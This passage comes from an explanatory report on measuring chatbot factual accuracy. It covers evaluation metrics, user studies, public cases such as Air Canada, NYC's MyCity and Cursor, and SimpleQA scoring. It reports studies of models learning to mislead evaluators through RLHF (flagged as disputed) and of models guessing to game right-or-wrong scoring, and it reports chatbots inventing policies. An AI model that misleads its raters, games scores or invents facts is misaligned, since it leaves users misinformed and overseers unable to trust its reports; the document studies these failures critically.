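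SSA = (share of sensible replies + share of specific replies) ÷ 2

The second question, whether a reply was specific, was meant to keep bland bots from scoring well. A test bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" was sensible 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the chatbot DialoGPT. Meena's best version scored 79% on the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), and humans scored 86%.

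The crowd workers were supposed to mark factually wrong replies as not sensible, but they judged by common sense. Common sense is enough to reject a claim that Paris is in Spain, but not an invented refund deadline. The rail bot's "90 days" sounds sensible and is specific, so it would probably get full marks, twice the score of "I don't know."

Google's later system LaMDA kept both questions and added ratings for interest, safety and groundedness. Thoppilan and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, explain that language models tend to produce statements that are plausible but incorrect, and they wanted replies that a reader could check against a known source. They defined the new score as follows:

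groundedness = replies whose claims about the outside world have support from authoritative sources ÷ all replies that make such claims

They also found that making the model larger improved its conversational quality more than its groundedness. A developer who looked only at the quality ratings would have overestimated the progress on facts.

### Useful answers with poor support

By early 2023 several search companies offered chatbots that cited web pages. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested four of them on 1,450 questions each, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four crowd workers who had passed a qualification test judged the answers. For each answer, they first rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was helpful and informative, and then compared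 its statements with the cited pages.

This second step produced two scores. Citation recall is the share of statements about the world that the citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

| System | Perceived usefulness (1–5) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
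| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

YouChat had the highest usefulness rating, although its citations fully supported only about one statement in nine. Across the four systems, usefulness ratings and citation precision had a correlation of −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only four pairs of averages. The pattern is also less consistent for recall, where perplexity.ai beat Bing Chat on both support and usefulness. The usefulness ratings span less than a third of a point. The safer conclusion is that raters gave all four systems high marks, which didn't reflect the very large differences in support.

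Liu, Zhang and Liang suspect that copying explains the inverse relationship. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which made its statements easy to support but not always relevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution. A system that copied less could write an answer that fitted the question better.

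The study measured groundedness, not factuality. The systems are also more than three years old, and the percentages say little about current ones.

### Whether people notice wrong answers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues tested whether programmers could spot errors when looking for them. They put 517 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow to the free version of ChatGPT, which was then based on GPT-3.5. They compared its answers with accepted human answers and documentation, and found incorrect information in 52% of them.

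Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones for up to eight of the questions. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. The programmers didn't know which answer was whose. They could search the web and run code, but not look up the original forum page. They failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers. Seven of the twelve said that clear, logical and complete-looking explanations had misled them.

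The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The often-quoted 77% is based on only about 20 choices (35% of 56 comparisons), and most of the ChatGPT answers in the test were wrong. The ratings did contain some information, since the programmers gave human answers an average of 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.2. But these were people with programming experience whose whole task was to judge answers, and a customer with a refund question is in a weaker position to spot a wrong one.

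Developers also use human approval to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to imitate people's judgements and then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. If people approve of convincing falsehoods, the chatbot may learn to produce them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one experiment, they used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The chatbot read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Readers who could consult the passage then had three minutes to decide whether the chatbot was right. In another experiment, programmers had ten minutes to judge a program.

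After the training, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points in this reading experiment and by 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely changed. Readers accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before the training and 70.2% after it. The share of wrong programs accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. Developers therefore can't use the study by Wen and colleagues to estimate how much more convincing false answers become after normal training on approval. The criticism applies less to the figures from before the training. At that stage, readers accepted over 40%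 of the wrong answers, even though they had the passage in front of them and earned more for correct judgements. They had only three minutes, however, which is a short time for a long text.

### How people check chatbot answers now

Newer experiments let people check answers for themselves, as they can in ordinary life. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a web search button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The researchers had wanted to reuse questions that language models had failed, but newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote five of the six questions themselves.

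Most participants fell into one of two groups: 82 consulted at least one non-AI website for every one of the six questions, and 63 never consulted one. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether participants checked its answers. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less. A company that relied on customers to report errors would therefore hear mostly from habitual checkers and almost never from a large group who accept whatever the chatbot writes.

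Checking answers didn't reliably help either. The number of ordinary web pages a participant opened didn't predict a correct answer. One likely reason is that the researchers had deliberately chosen wrong answers that were common in search results. Consulting another AI tool, however, was associated with higher accuracy.

Half of the participants saw a "warm" chatbot, which gave the same information with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". The warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer. It had no statistically significant effect on how often they chose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, so the evidence for harm is mixed. Still, a company might add friendliness to raise its satisfaction scores without making any answer more accurate.

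*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people use AI answers. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. Most studies measure only whether users act on the answer. Few directly study people using a real company's chatbot, so the evidence comes mainly from related settings such as search, quizzes and medical questions.

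In one experiment in the review, Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) had people choose cars using either a normal search engine or one based on a language model. Those who used the language model were more satisfied, even when their decisions were less accurate. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that adding explanations to answers made people rate them more highly and ask fewer follow-up questions, but also rely more on the incorrect ones. On a service dashboard, this would look like an improvement, with higher ratings and shorter conversations. Citing sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, probably because it made answers easier to check.

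General warnings do little to fix this. Medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as those who saw no warning (Kıyak et al., 2026). Blanchard and colleagues conclude that measuring users' satisfaction or their confidence in an answer can't replace measuring whether they rely on it appropriately.

### What complaints, repeat contacts and flags catch

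Customers do react to errors they recognise. In *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026), 590 consumers from 15 European countries read about a shopping assistant that gave either accurate or false advice. Those who read the false version felt much more let down by the service, with an average score of 4.48 compared with 2.18. Participants who felt more let down tended to be more sceptical and less trusting, and those with less trust intended more strongly to criticise the assistant to others. The participants responded to a written scenario, so the study measures how people expect to react to an error they notice, not how often they notice one.

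Complaints, thumbs down and repeat contacts can therefore reveal two kinds of error quite well. The first is obvious on the spot, such as a dead link, the wrong product name or a statement that contradicts the customer's own booking. The second soon causes the customer a problem that they can trace to the bot. The rail passenger will probably complain when the company refuses the refund, but perhaps weeks later and by telephone. To connect that call with the chat, the company would need to link each customer's contacts across channels and look back further than a few hours or days.

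Customer reports are much worse at revealing false answers that understate customers' rights than those that overstate them. Suppose the bot wrongly tells a passenger that a refundable ticket is non-refundable. The passenger gives up, the company keeps the money, and nothing later exposes the mistake. Customers are thus more likely to report false promises than false refusals, and a company that corrects only what they report will leave more of the false refusals in place. Reports will also miss bad advice whose effects come late or have several possible causes.

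Signs of a false answer can appear when the bot has said nothing false. Customers may flag a true answer because they dislike the policy it describes. Lock Lee's firm found that nearly 30% of 1,393 questions to its own chatbot were follow-ups, which could mean that users were interested or that the first answer had failed. Even a bad outcome doesn't prove the bot was wrong. In a medical experiment that Blanchard and colleagues summarise, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten scenarios. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%.

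Flags are therefore a good way to find errors but a poor way to count them. Suppose customers flag 2% of a bot's answers and half of those are wrong, while only 5% of the unflagged answers are wrong. A flagged answer is then ten times as likely to contain an error. The overall error rate is

0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 5.9%

and the flagged answers account for only 1 percentage point of it, or about a sixth of all the errors. A company can learn a lot from reading the flagged answers, and can turn them into test questions. To learn the 5% figure, it has to check a random sample of the answers that nobody complained about.

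## Cases of false chatbot answers that were first accepted as correct

A chatbot's false answer usually becomes public because someone compares it with a record that the first reader didn't consult. That person may be a journalist, a researcher, or a customer whose claim the company has refused. Errors that nobody had reason to check stay hidden, so the known cases are a biased sample and can't give an error rate. They can still show what kind of check would have caught each error earlier.

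Companies rarely publish their internal scores, so in most of these cases we can establish only that people accepted the answer. Only the New York case includes evidence that the operator's own figures looked good.

### The launch demonstrations of chat search

In February 2023 Microsoft and Google each presented a chatbot connected to web search. Each company chose its own examples, and both sets included false answers. *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* (2023) compares these answers with their sources.

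Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi opened a quarterly financial report from the clothing company Gap and asked the new Bing for the key takeaways. Bing then produced a table comparing Gap with its competitor Lululemon. Some of the errors were:

| Item | Bing's answer | Company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap, adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 |
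| Gap, sales outlook | growth in the low double digits | possible fall in the mid-single digits |
| Gap, cash | $1.4 billion | $679 million |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19.0% |
| Lululemon, earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

In the comparison table, three of the six figures for each company were wrong. Most of the wrong figures were plausible enough that a viewer would have had to open the reports to notice the errors.

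Bing also named the rock singer Gackt as a top Japanese poet and gave wrong opening hours for nightclubs in Mexico City. In 12 further examples that Microsoft published, the paper found at least 21 pieces of content that were ungrounded, meaning they had no basis in the cited sources. Some of them may still be true.

In a single sentence, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first images of a planet outside the solar system, which came from the Very Large Telescope. Astrophysicists pointed this out within about two days. Google's share price fell by nearly 8%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. Lists of Bing's errors appeared about a week after Microsoft's event. The difference in timing makes sense because an astronomer could recognise Bard's mistake from memory, while few people know Gap's adjusted operating margin.

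It isn't known whether either company checked the answers before showing them. Checking each figure against the report on the screen would have revealed Bing's errors, while checking Bard's answer required an outside reference, such as NASA's records.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Canadian small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024) closely resembles the earlier example of the rail passenger.

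On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel.

Moffatt believed the chatbot and booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day, then a return flight five days later. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada on the first day, and an employee quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 per flight. There is no evidence that they discussed applying for the fare afterwards, so the call didn't expose the error.

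The error surfaced because Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat and applied for the refund on 17 November 2022. After weeks of emails, an employee admitted on 8 February 2023, 89 days after the chat, that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee said the company had noted the issue so it could update the bot, but Air Canada still didn't pay. The tribunal decided the case on 14 February 2024 and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

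Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the information its chatbot gave and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected both arguments. He found that the company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.

The decision doesn't establish that a language model hallucinated the answer, though people often cite the case as an example of that. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT later that month. An outdated or badly worded template would explain the answer equally well. The decision also contains nothing about how Air Canada scored the conversation. Some vendors would have counted it as resolved when Moffatt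 left without asking for more help, but Air Canada may not have.

The simplest check would have been to compare the chatbot's reply with the page it linked to. This would have revealed a contradiction, but not which version was right. An evaluator would need the airline's tariff, which contains its contractual terms, to determine that. Air Canada relied on the tariff in its defence but never gave the tribunal the relevant part.

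### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In late March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was telling businesses to break the law. *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (The Markup, 2026) recounts that the bot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. The bot also told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

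The false answers had been available to the public for up to six months before the reporters found them by asking questions and comparing the answers with the law. It is unknown whether any business acted on the advice. If one did, the people harmed would have been workers, tenants or shoppers who had never seen the conversation, so the city couldn't have relied on them to report a false answer.

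The city kept the bot online, Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *New York City’s AI chatbot*. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. Rakesh Malhotra, whose company worked on the tool, had said people should "expect some bumps", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Officials added a warning not to treat the answers as legal advice, improved some answers, and appeared to narrow the range of questions the bot would take. In March 2025 they widened the bot's scope to general city services.

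The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) records a rare dispute over a public chatbot's internal scores. The technology office told the auditors that the bot was consistently over 95% accurate, had almost no hallucinations and received negative feedback on about 2.25% of responses. The auditors challenged the accuracy and negative feedback figures because of how the office had counted.

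The office had calculated accuracy by dividing the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts "recorded", not the number of questions asked. The weekly reports for August 2025 gave rates from 84.8% to 92.7% when the denominator was questions asked. For example, if users asked 1,000 questions, and the office recorded 900 of them and counted 860 answers as accurate, the rate would be 95.6% by the office's method and 86% by the auditors'. The office also left out answers it had classified as "Room for Improvement".

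The auditors changed the denominator but kept the office's judgements of which answers were right, so their range is not an independent measurement of accuracy either. They doubted those judgements because the August report recorded no inconsistent answers, while their own tests quickly found some. The bot first refused to answer a question about business rubbish, then answered the same question in detail. Changing "NYC" to "nyc" could change the result, as could reordering the words in a question about summer camps.

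The feedback figures differ for a similar reason. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and gave 70 ratings, 50 of which were thumbs down. The auditors divided 50 by 70 and reported 71% negative feedback. Dividing 50 by 2,200 gives about 2.3%, close to the office's figure. Neither percentage measures how many answers were false. The office's method counts everyone who didn't vote as satisfied, while the auditors' percentage covers only the 3% of questions that received a vote.

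The claim of almost no hallucinations is also hard to interpret, because the office's definition mixed factuality with groundedness. It covered false or fabricated answers as well as answers that drew on content outside two city sources. It did not cover unanswered questions, which made up many of the failures in the office's own reports. In a sample of 48 questions that the bot should have answered, it failed to answer 23, including one about who the mayor was.

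These scores date from 2025, so they can't be used to tell what the office's reports showed in early 2024, when the bot was giving the illegal advice. The office gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, but it was too brief for them to tell whether anyone had tested for wrong or inconsistent answers. Testing the bot before launch against a list of common legal questions with answers approved by city lawyers would probably have caught the errors about tips, vouchers and cash. Testers would have had to ask each question several times and in different wordings to catch the inconsistency.

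In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible budget cut. By 4 February, 22 months after the first report, the city had taken it down. The only explanation on the chatbot's page was that its beta test had ended.

### Cursor's invented device limit

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed customer support to ask why. A bot replied under the name "Sam" that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure, but Cursor had no such policy.

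The user believed the reply and posted about it on Reddit, where other customers who worked on several machines said they were cancelling. Within hours the company replied that the policy didn't exist and that its support bot had given an incorrect answer. Co-founder Michael Truell later apologised, said a change to login security had probably caused the logouts, and promised to label AI replies to support emails.

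This is a false refusal, which customers are less likely to report than a false promise. It was discovered because the supposed rule was new and inconvenient, and because customers could compare their experiences in a public forum. If Sam had invented a rule that few people minded, the error might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* describes a confabulated policy as one that a system makes up to fill a gap in its knowledge, and points out that it looks genuine to a customer who receives it through the company's own support channel. The public evidence on the Cursor case consists mainly of posts by users and the company, which don't establish how many customers received the false answer or how the bot produced it. A system that required every policy in a reply to match a current policy document would have blocked the answer, because no document contained that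 policy.

### Two German rulings in 2026

A cosmetic medicine business's chatbot falsely described the two doctors who ran the business as specialists in "aesthetic medicine" or in "plastic and aesthetic surgery". A consumer organisation sued under the German law against misleading commercial practices. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible regardless of what data the chatbot had learned from or been given. The court prohibited the false claims but allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the legal question was new.

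Patients have little reason to doubt what a clinic tells them about its own doctors. Comparing the chatbot's statements with the doctors' certificates would have exposed the error.

The other ruling concerned Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, which had falsely linked two publishers to fraud and scams. RIMPA's *German Court Rules Google Can Be Held Liable for AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) reports that the claims appeared in none of the search results. Google's system had created them by misinterpreting and combining several sources. An evaluator who checked only whether each cited page existed and was relevant could have missed this. Evaluators also need to check whether any page supports the specific claim about the company named.

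Google argued that users could check for themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The Munich Regional Court disagreed and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (quoted in Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the court found a disclaimer insufficient and that Google planned to appeal. The ruling is narrow. It is a preliminary injunction under German law about particular statements, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. TechHelp dates the ruling to 28 May, but ASIS International dates it to 12 June.

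The two German courts and the Canadian tribunal treated the statement as the company's own, regardless of how the software had produced it. Factuality therefore matters more than groundedness to a company assessing its legal exposure.

### How often consumer assistants fail a test

These cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate because they come without a count of the correct answers the same systems gave. Systematic tests count all the answers, but their results depend heavily on how the testers define a failure.

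In September 2026 the British company Saturn published *Artificial Authority*, a test of consumer assistants, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. It reports that the models made mistakes 57% of the time on questions about financial advice. Saturn has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI software to financial advisers. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) puts the number of advisers at over 6,500.

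Each of 18 models answered 121 questions five times, for a total of 10,890 answers. The headline figure excludes one retired model. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Randall's account doesn't specify whether people or a language model graded the answers, or how often two graders would have agreed.

Fairly good answers can have a high failure rate under such a strict standard. Suppose a question has eight requirements and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one. Its chance of meeting all eight is 0.9⁸, or 43%, the same as the average pass rate in Saturn's test. The actual number of requirements may differ, but the example shows that "wrong 57% of the time" needn't mean that most of the statements were false.

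The types of failure support this reading. Of the failed answers, 37.1% were classified as incomplete in some general way, 18.4% as lacking a required figure, limit or deadline, 6.1% as inventing rules and 2.3% as giving outdated rules. If each failed answer has only one type, invented or outdated rules were the main fault in about 5% of all answers (8.4% of the 57% that failed). If every failure outside the first two types was a false statement, the share would be about 25% (44.5% of the 57%). The true share of answers with a false statement could be higher still, because an answer classified as incomplete may also contain one.

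Both omissions and false statements in financial advice can cost people money. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* lists some of the worst answers. Claude cited a nonexistent rule that graduates who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans. A Gemini model told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score, although it can. A pension tax error by Claude Haiku 4.5 could have led to a charge of £17,500.

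The average pass rate was 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest, so a test with fewer hard questions would have produced a higher overall pass rate. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61% of all questions but only 33% of the hard ones.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact put questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. It scored factuality separately from sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current or applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. The consumer group Which? found that Copilot overgeneralised in a similar way, telling users they were always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. Full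 Fact graded answers to only 22 questions, so its results can't be turned into a general error rate.

### The errors and the checks that would have exposed them

| Case | Type of error | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Bing demonstration, 2023 | figures that contradict the supplied report | compare every figure with the report |
| Bard demonstration, 2023 | false fact about the world | look the claim up in an independent reference |
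| Air Canada, 2022 | reply that contradicts the company's own page | compare the reply with the page it links to, and both with the tariff |
| MyCity, 2023–2026 | misstated law; different answers to the same question | ask legal questions with known answers, repeatedly and in several wordings |
| Cursor, 2025 | invented policy | require a current policy document for every policy mentioned |
| German clinic, 2026 ruling | false professional titles | compare the titles with the doctors' certificates |
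| Google AI Overviews, 2026 ruling | false claim assembled from several sources | check whether any source supports the claim about that company |

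## Testing with short questions that have known answers

The simplest way to measure factuality is to ask a chatbot questions with known answers. Only one claim in each reply matters, so the grader can check it against an answer key instead of picking claims out of a long text.

### Building the test

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in 2024, is a widely used test of this kind. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. One hired worker wrote a question and its answer, and linked to a web page that supported the answer. A second worker answered the question without seeing the first worker's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the workers' sources came from at least two different websites.

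Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails this rule because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct, so a trainer had to ask for the city or the company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a television character's partner had to name the season.

A rail company could write its own questions to test its chatbot. "Is my ticket refundable?" has no single answer, because it depends on the ticket and the date. A better question is "Under the rules in force on 1 December 2026, until when can a passenger claim a refund on a standard single?", with the answer "until departure". Asking for a time is also better than asking for a yes or no, because a chatbot that guesses will get about half of yes-or-no questions right.

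The grader then gives each reply one of three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | Rule | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
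| Not attempted | lacks the whole reference answer but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

A language model grades the replies. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades, though they did not formally study the grader's errors.

Answer keys also contain errors. A third trainer answered 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues traced 15 of the 56 to the grader, 13 to slips by the trainer, and 28 to faults in the test itself. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are defective, so a model that knew every fact would score about 97%. Some of the defective questions are ambiguous, such as one that asks for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. On others, reputable sources disagree. For example, two sources give different dates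 for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

### From misconceptions to obscure facts

An influential earlier test, TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), consists of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. It measures whether a model repeats falsehoods common in its training text. Repeating such falsehoods is only one source of error, and developers can reduce it with further training. A refusal to comment also counts as truthful, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness as well.

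SimpleQA covers a wide range of facts, from science and politics to art and television, and grades declined questions separately from right and wrong answers. Its questions are deliberately hard because models had nearly mastered older trivia collections such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The trainers who wrote the questions saw four answers to each from OpenAI models, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A model that fails 40% of SimpleQA would therefore probably fail a much smaller share of the questions people ordinarily ask.

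*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and an unbalanced mix of questions. It replaces that set with 1,000 filtered and corrected questions and gives the grader better instructions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test that starts from questions that interest many users, keeps the difficult ones, and requires Wikipedia to support every answer.

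These tests are mainly useful for models that answer from memory. A model with web search can look up the answers to SimpleQA questions. Each answer had to be supported by at least two websites, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. A good model with search can therefore come close to the 97% ceiling, which makes it hard to distinguish such systems with this test.

### Two meanings of "hallucination rate"

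The three grades yield several rates. In the formulas below, *C* is the number of correct replies, *W* the number of wrong ones and *N* the number of questions not attempted.

| Rate | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *C* ÷ (*C* + *W* + *N*) | how often the user gets the right answer |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | *C* ÷ (*C* + *W*) | how far the user can trust an answer, if the bot gives one |
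| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | *W* ÷ (*C* + *W* + *N*) | how often the user gets a wrong answer |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | *W* ÷ (*W* + *N*) | how often the bot gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one |

Published reports call both of the last two the "hallucination rate". The GPT-5 system card gives an accuracy and a hallucination rate on SimpleQA, without web search, for seven models. OpenAI doesn't define the rate for this table, but the figures fit a share of all questions. Accuracy and hallucination rate never add up to more than 1, and for o3 they add up to exactly 1, which means that o3 attempted every question. On that reading, the other columns follow by arithmetic:

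| Model | Accuracy | Wrong ÷ all questions | Not attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | Wrong ÷ not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% | 89% |
| OpenAI o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 49% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% | 93% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | 33% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | 99% |
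| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% | 35% |

Out of 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55 correctly and 40 wrongly, and declined 5. Its hallucination rate is therefore 40% as a share of all questions, but about 89% as a share of the 45 it didn't answer correctly. The choice of definition can also change how models rank. gpt-5-thinking does better than gpt-5-main by the first definition but slightly worse by the second, although the second gap is small enough to come from rounding.

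Comparing gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions, while o4-mini answered nearly all of them. On 1,000 questions, o4-mini would give 20 more correct answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but also 490 more wrong ones. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, yet most companies would prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini for a customer-service bot, especially if the bot could pass declined questions to a human.

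A company that wants to know how many customers will get wrong answers should measure wrong answers as a share of all questions. Measuring them as a share of questions not answered correctly, which include refusals, is better for studying whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, but it can make a very accurate model look bad. A model with 99 correct answers, one wrong answer and no refusals would have a hallucination rate of 100% by that definition.

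### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of scoring models encourages them to guess. Their argument has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text.

To generate only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn, so it must have seen each one, preferably often. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

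This bound applies to models that closely match the statistics of their training text, so it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A system that looked answers up in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

The second part of the argument is that models still guess, even after developers have trained them further to be useful, because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. If a model has probability *q* of being right, answering earns *q* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so answering is better whenever *q* is above zero, even for a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance. Developers who select and tune models by these scores will favour the ones that guess.

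Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale may still put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Combining two rates doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Wei and colleagues summarise SimpleQA results with an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions:

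F = 2*C* ÷ (2*C* + 2*W* + *N*)

An extra guess raises a model's F-score on average if the guess's probability of being right is more than half that score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% in 2024, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have raised its score on average.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and set a penalty that makes guessing below it unprofitable. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. The average score for answering is

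*q* − (1 − *q*)*k*

which is above zero only if *q* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). For the break-even point to fall at the chosen threshold, *t* must equal *k* ÷ (1 + *k*), and solving for the penalty gives

*k* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but 2 corresponds to *t* = 2/3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being correct gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. If the chance is only 60%, the model should decline, because answering loses 0.6 points on average.

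The effect on a ranking can be large. The next table applies three penalties to the SimpleQA results in the GPT-5 system card:

| Average score per question | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.65 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.56 |
| o4-mini | 0.24 | −0.51 | −2.01 |
| "I don't know" to everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

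With a penalty of 3, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking, even though gpt-5-thinking answers many more questions correctly, and a program that declines every question scores higher than all three models. These scores are not a fair test of the proposal, because the models might have declined more often if their instructions had mentioned the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues argue that an arbitrary threshold still allows objective grading if the instructions state it. This answers the objection that any threshold is arbitrary because the harm from a wrong answer depends on who is asking and why. They accept that a penalty that matched real harm would be impractical. Evaluators can also test the same model at several thresholds and see whether it declines more often as the penalty rises. If the threshold is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious to make the model, and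 no single model will be best for every penalty.

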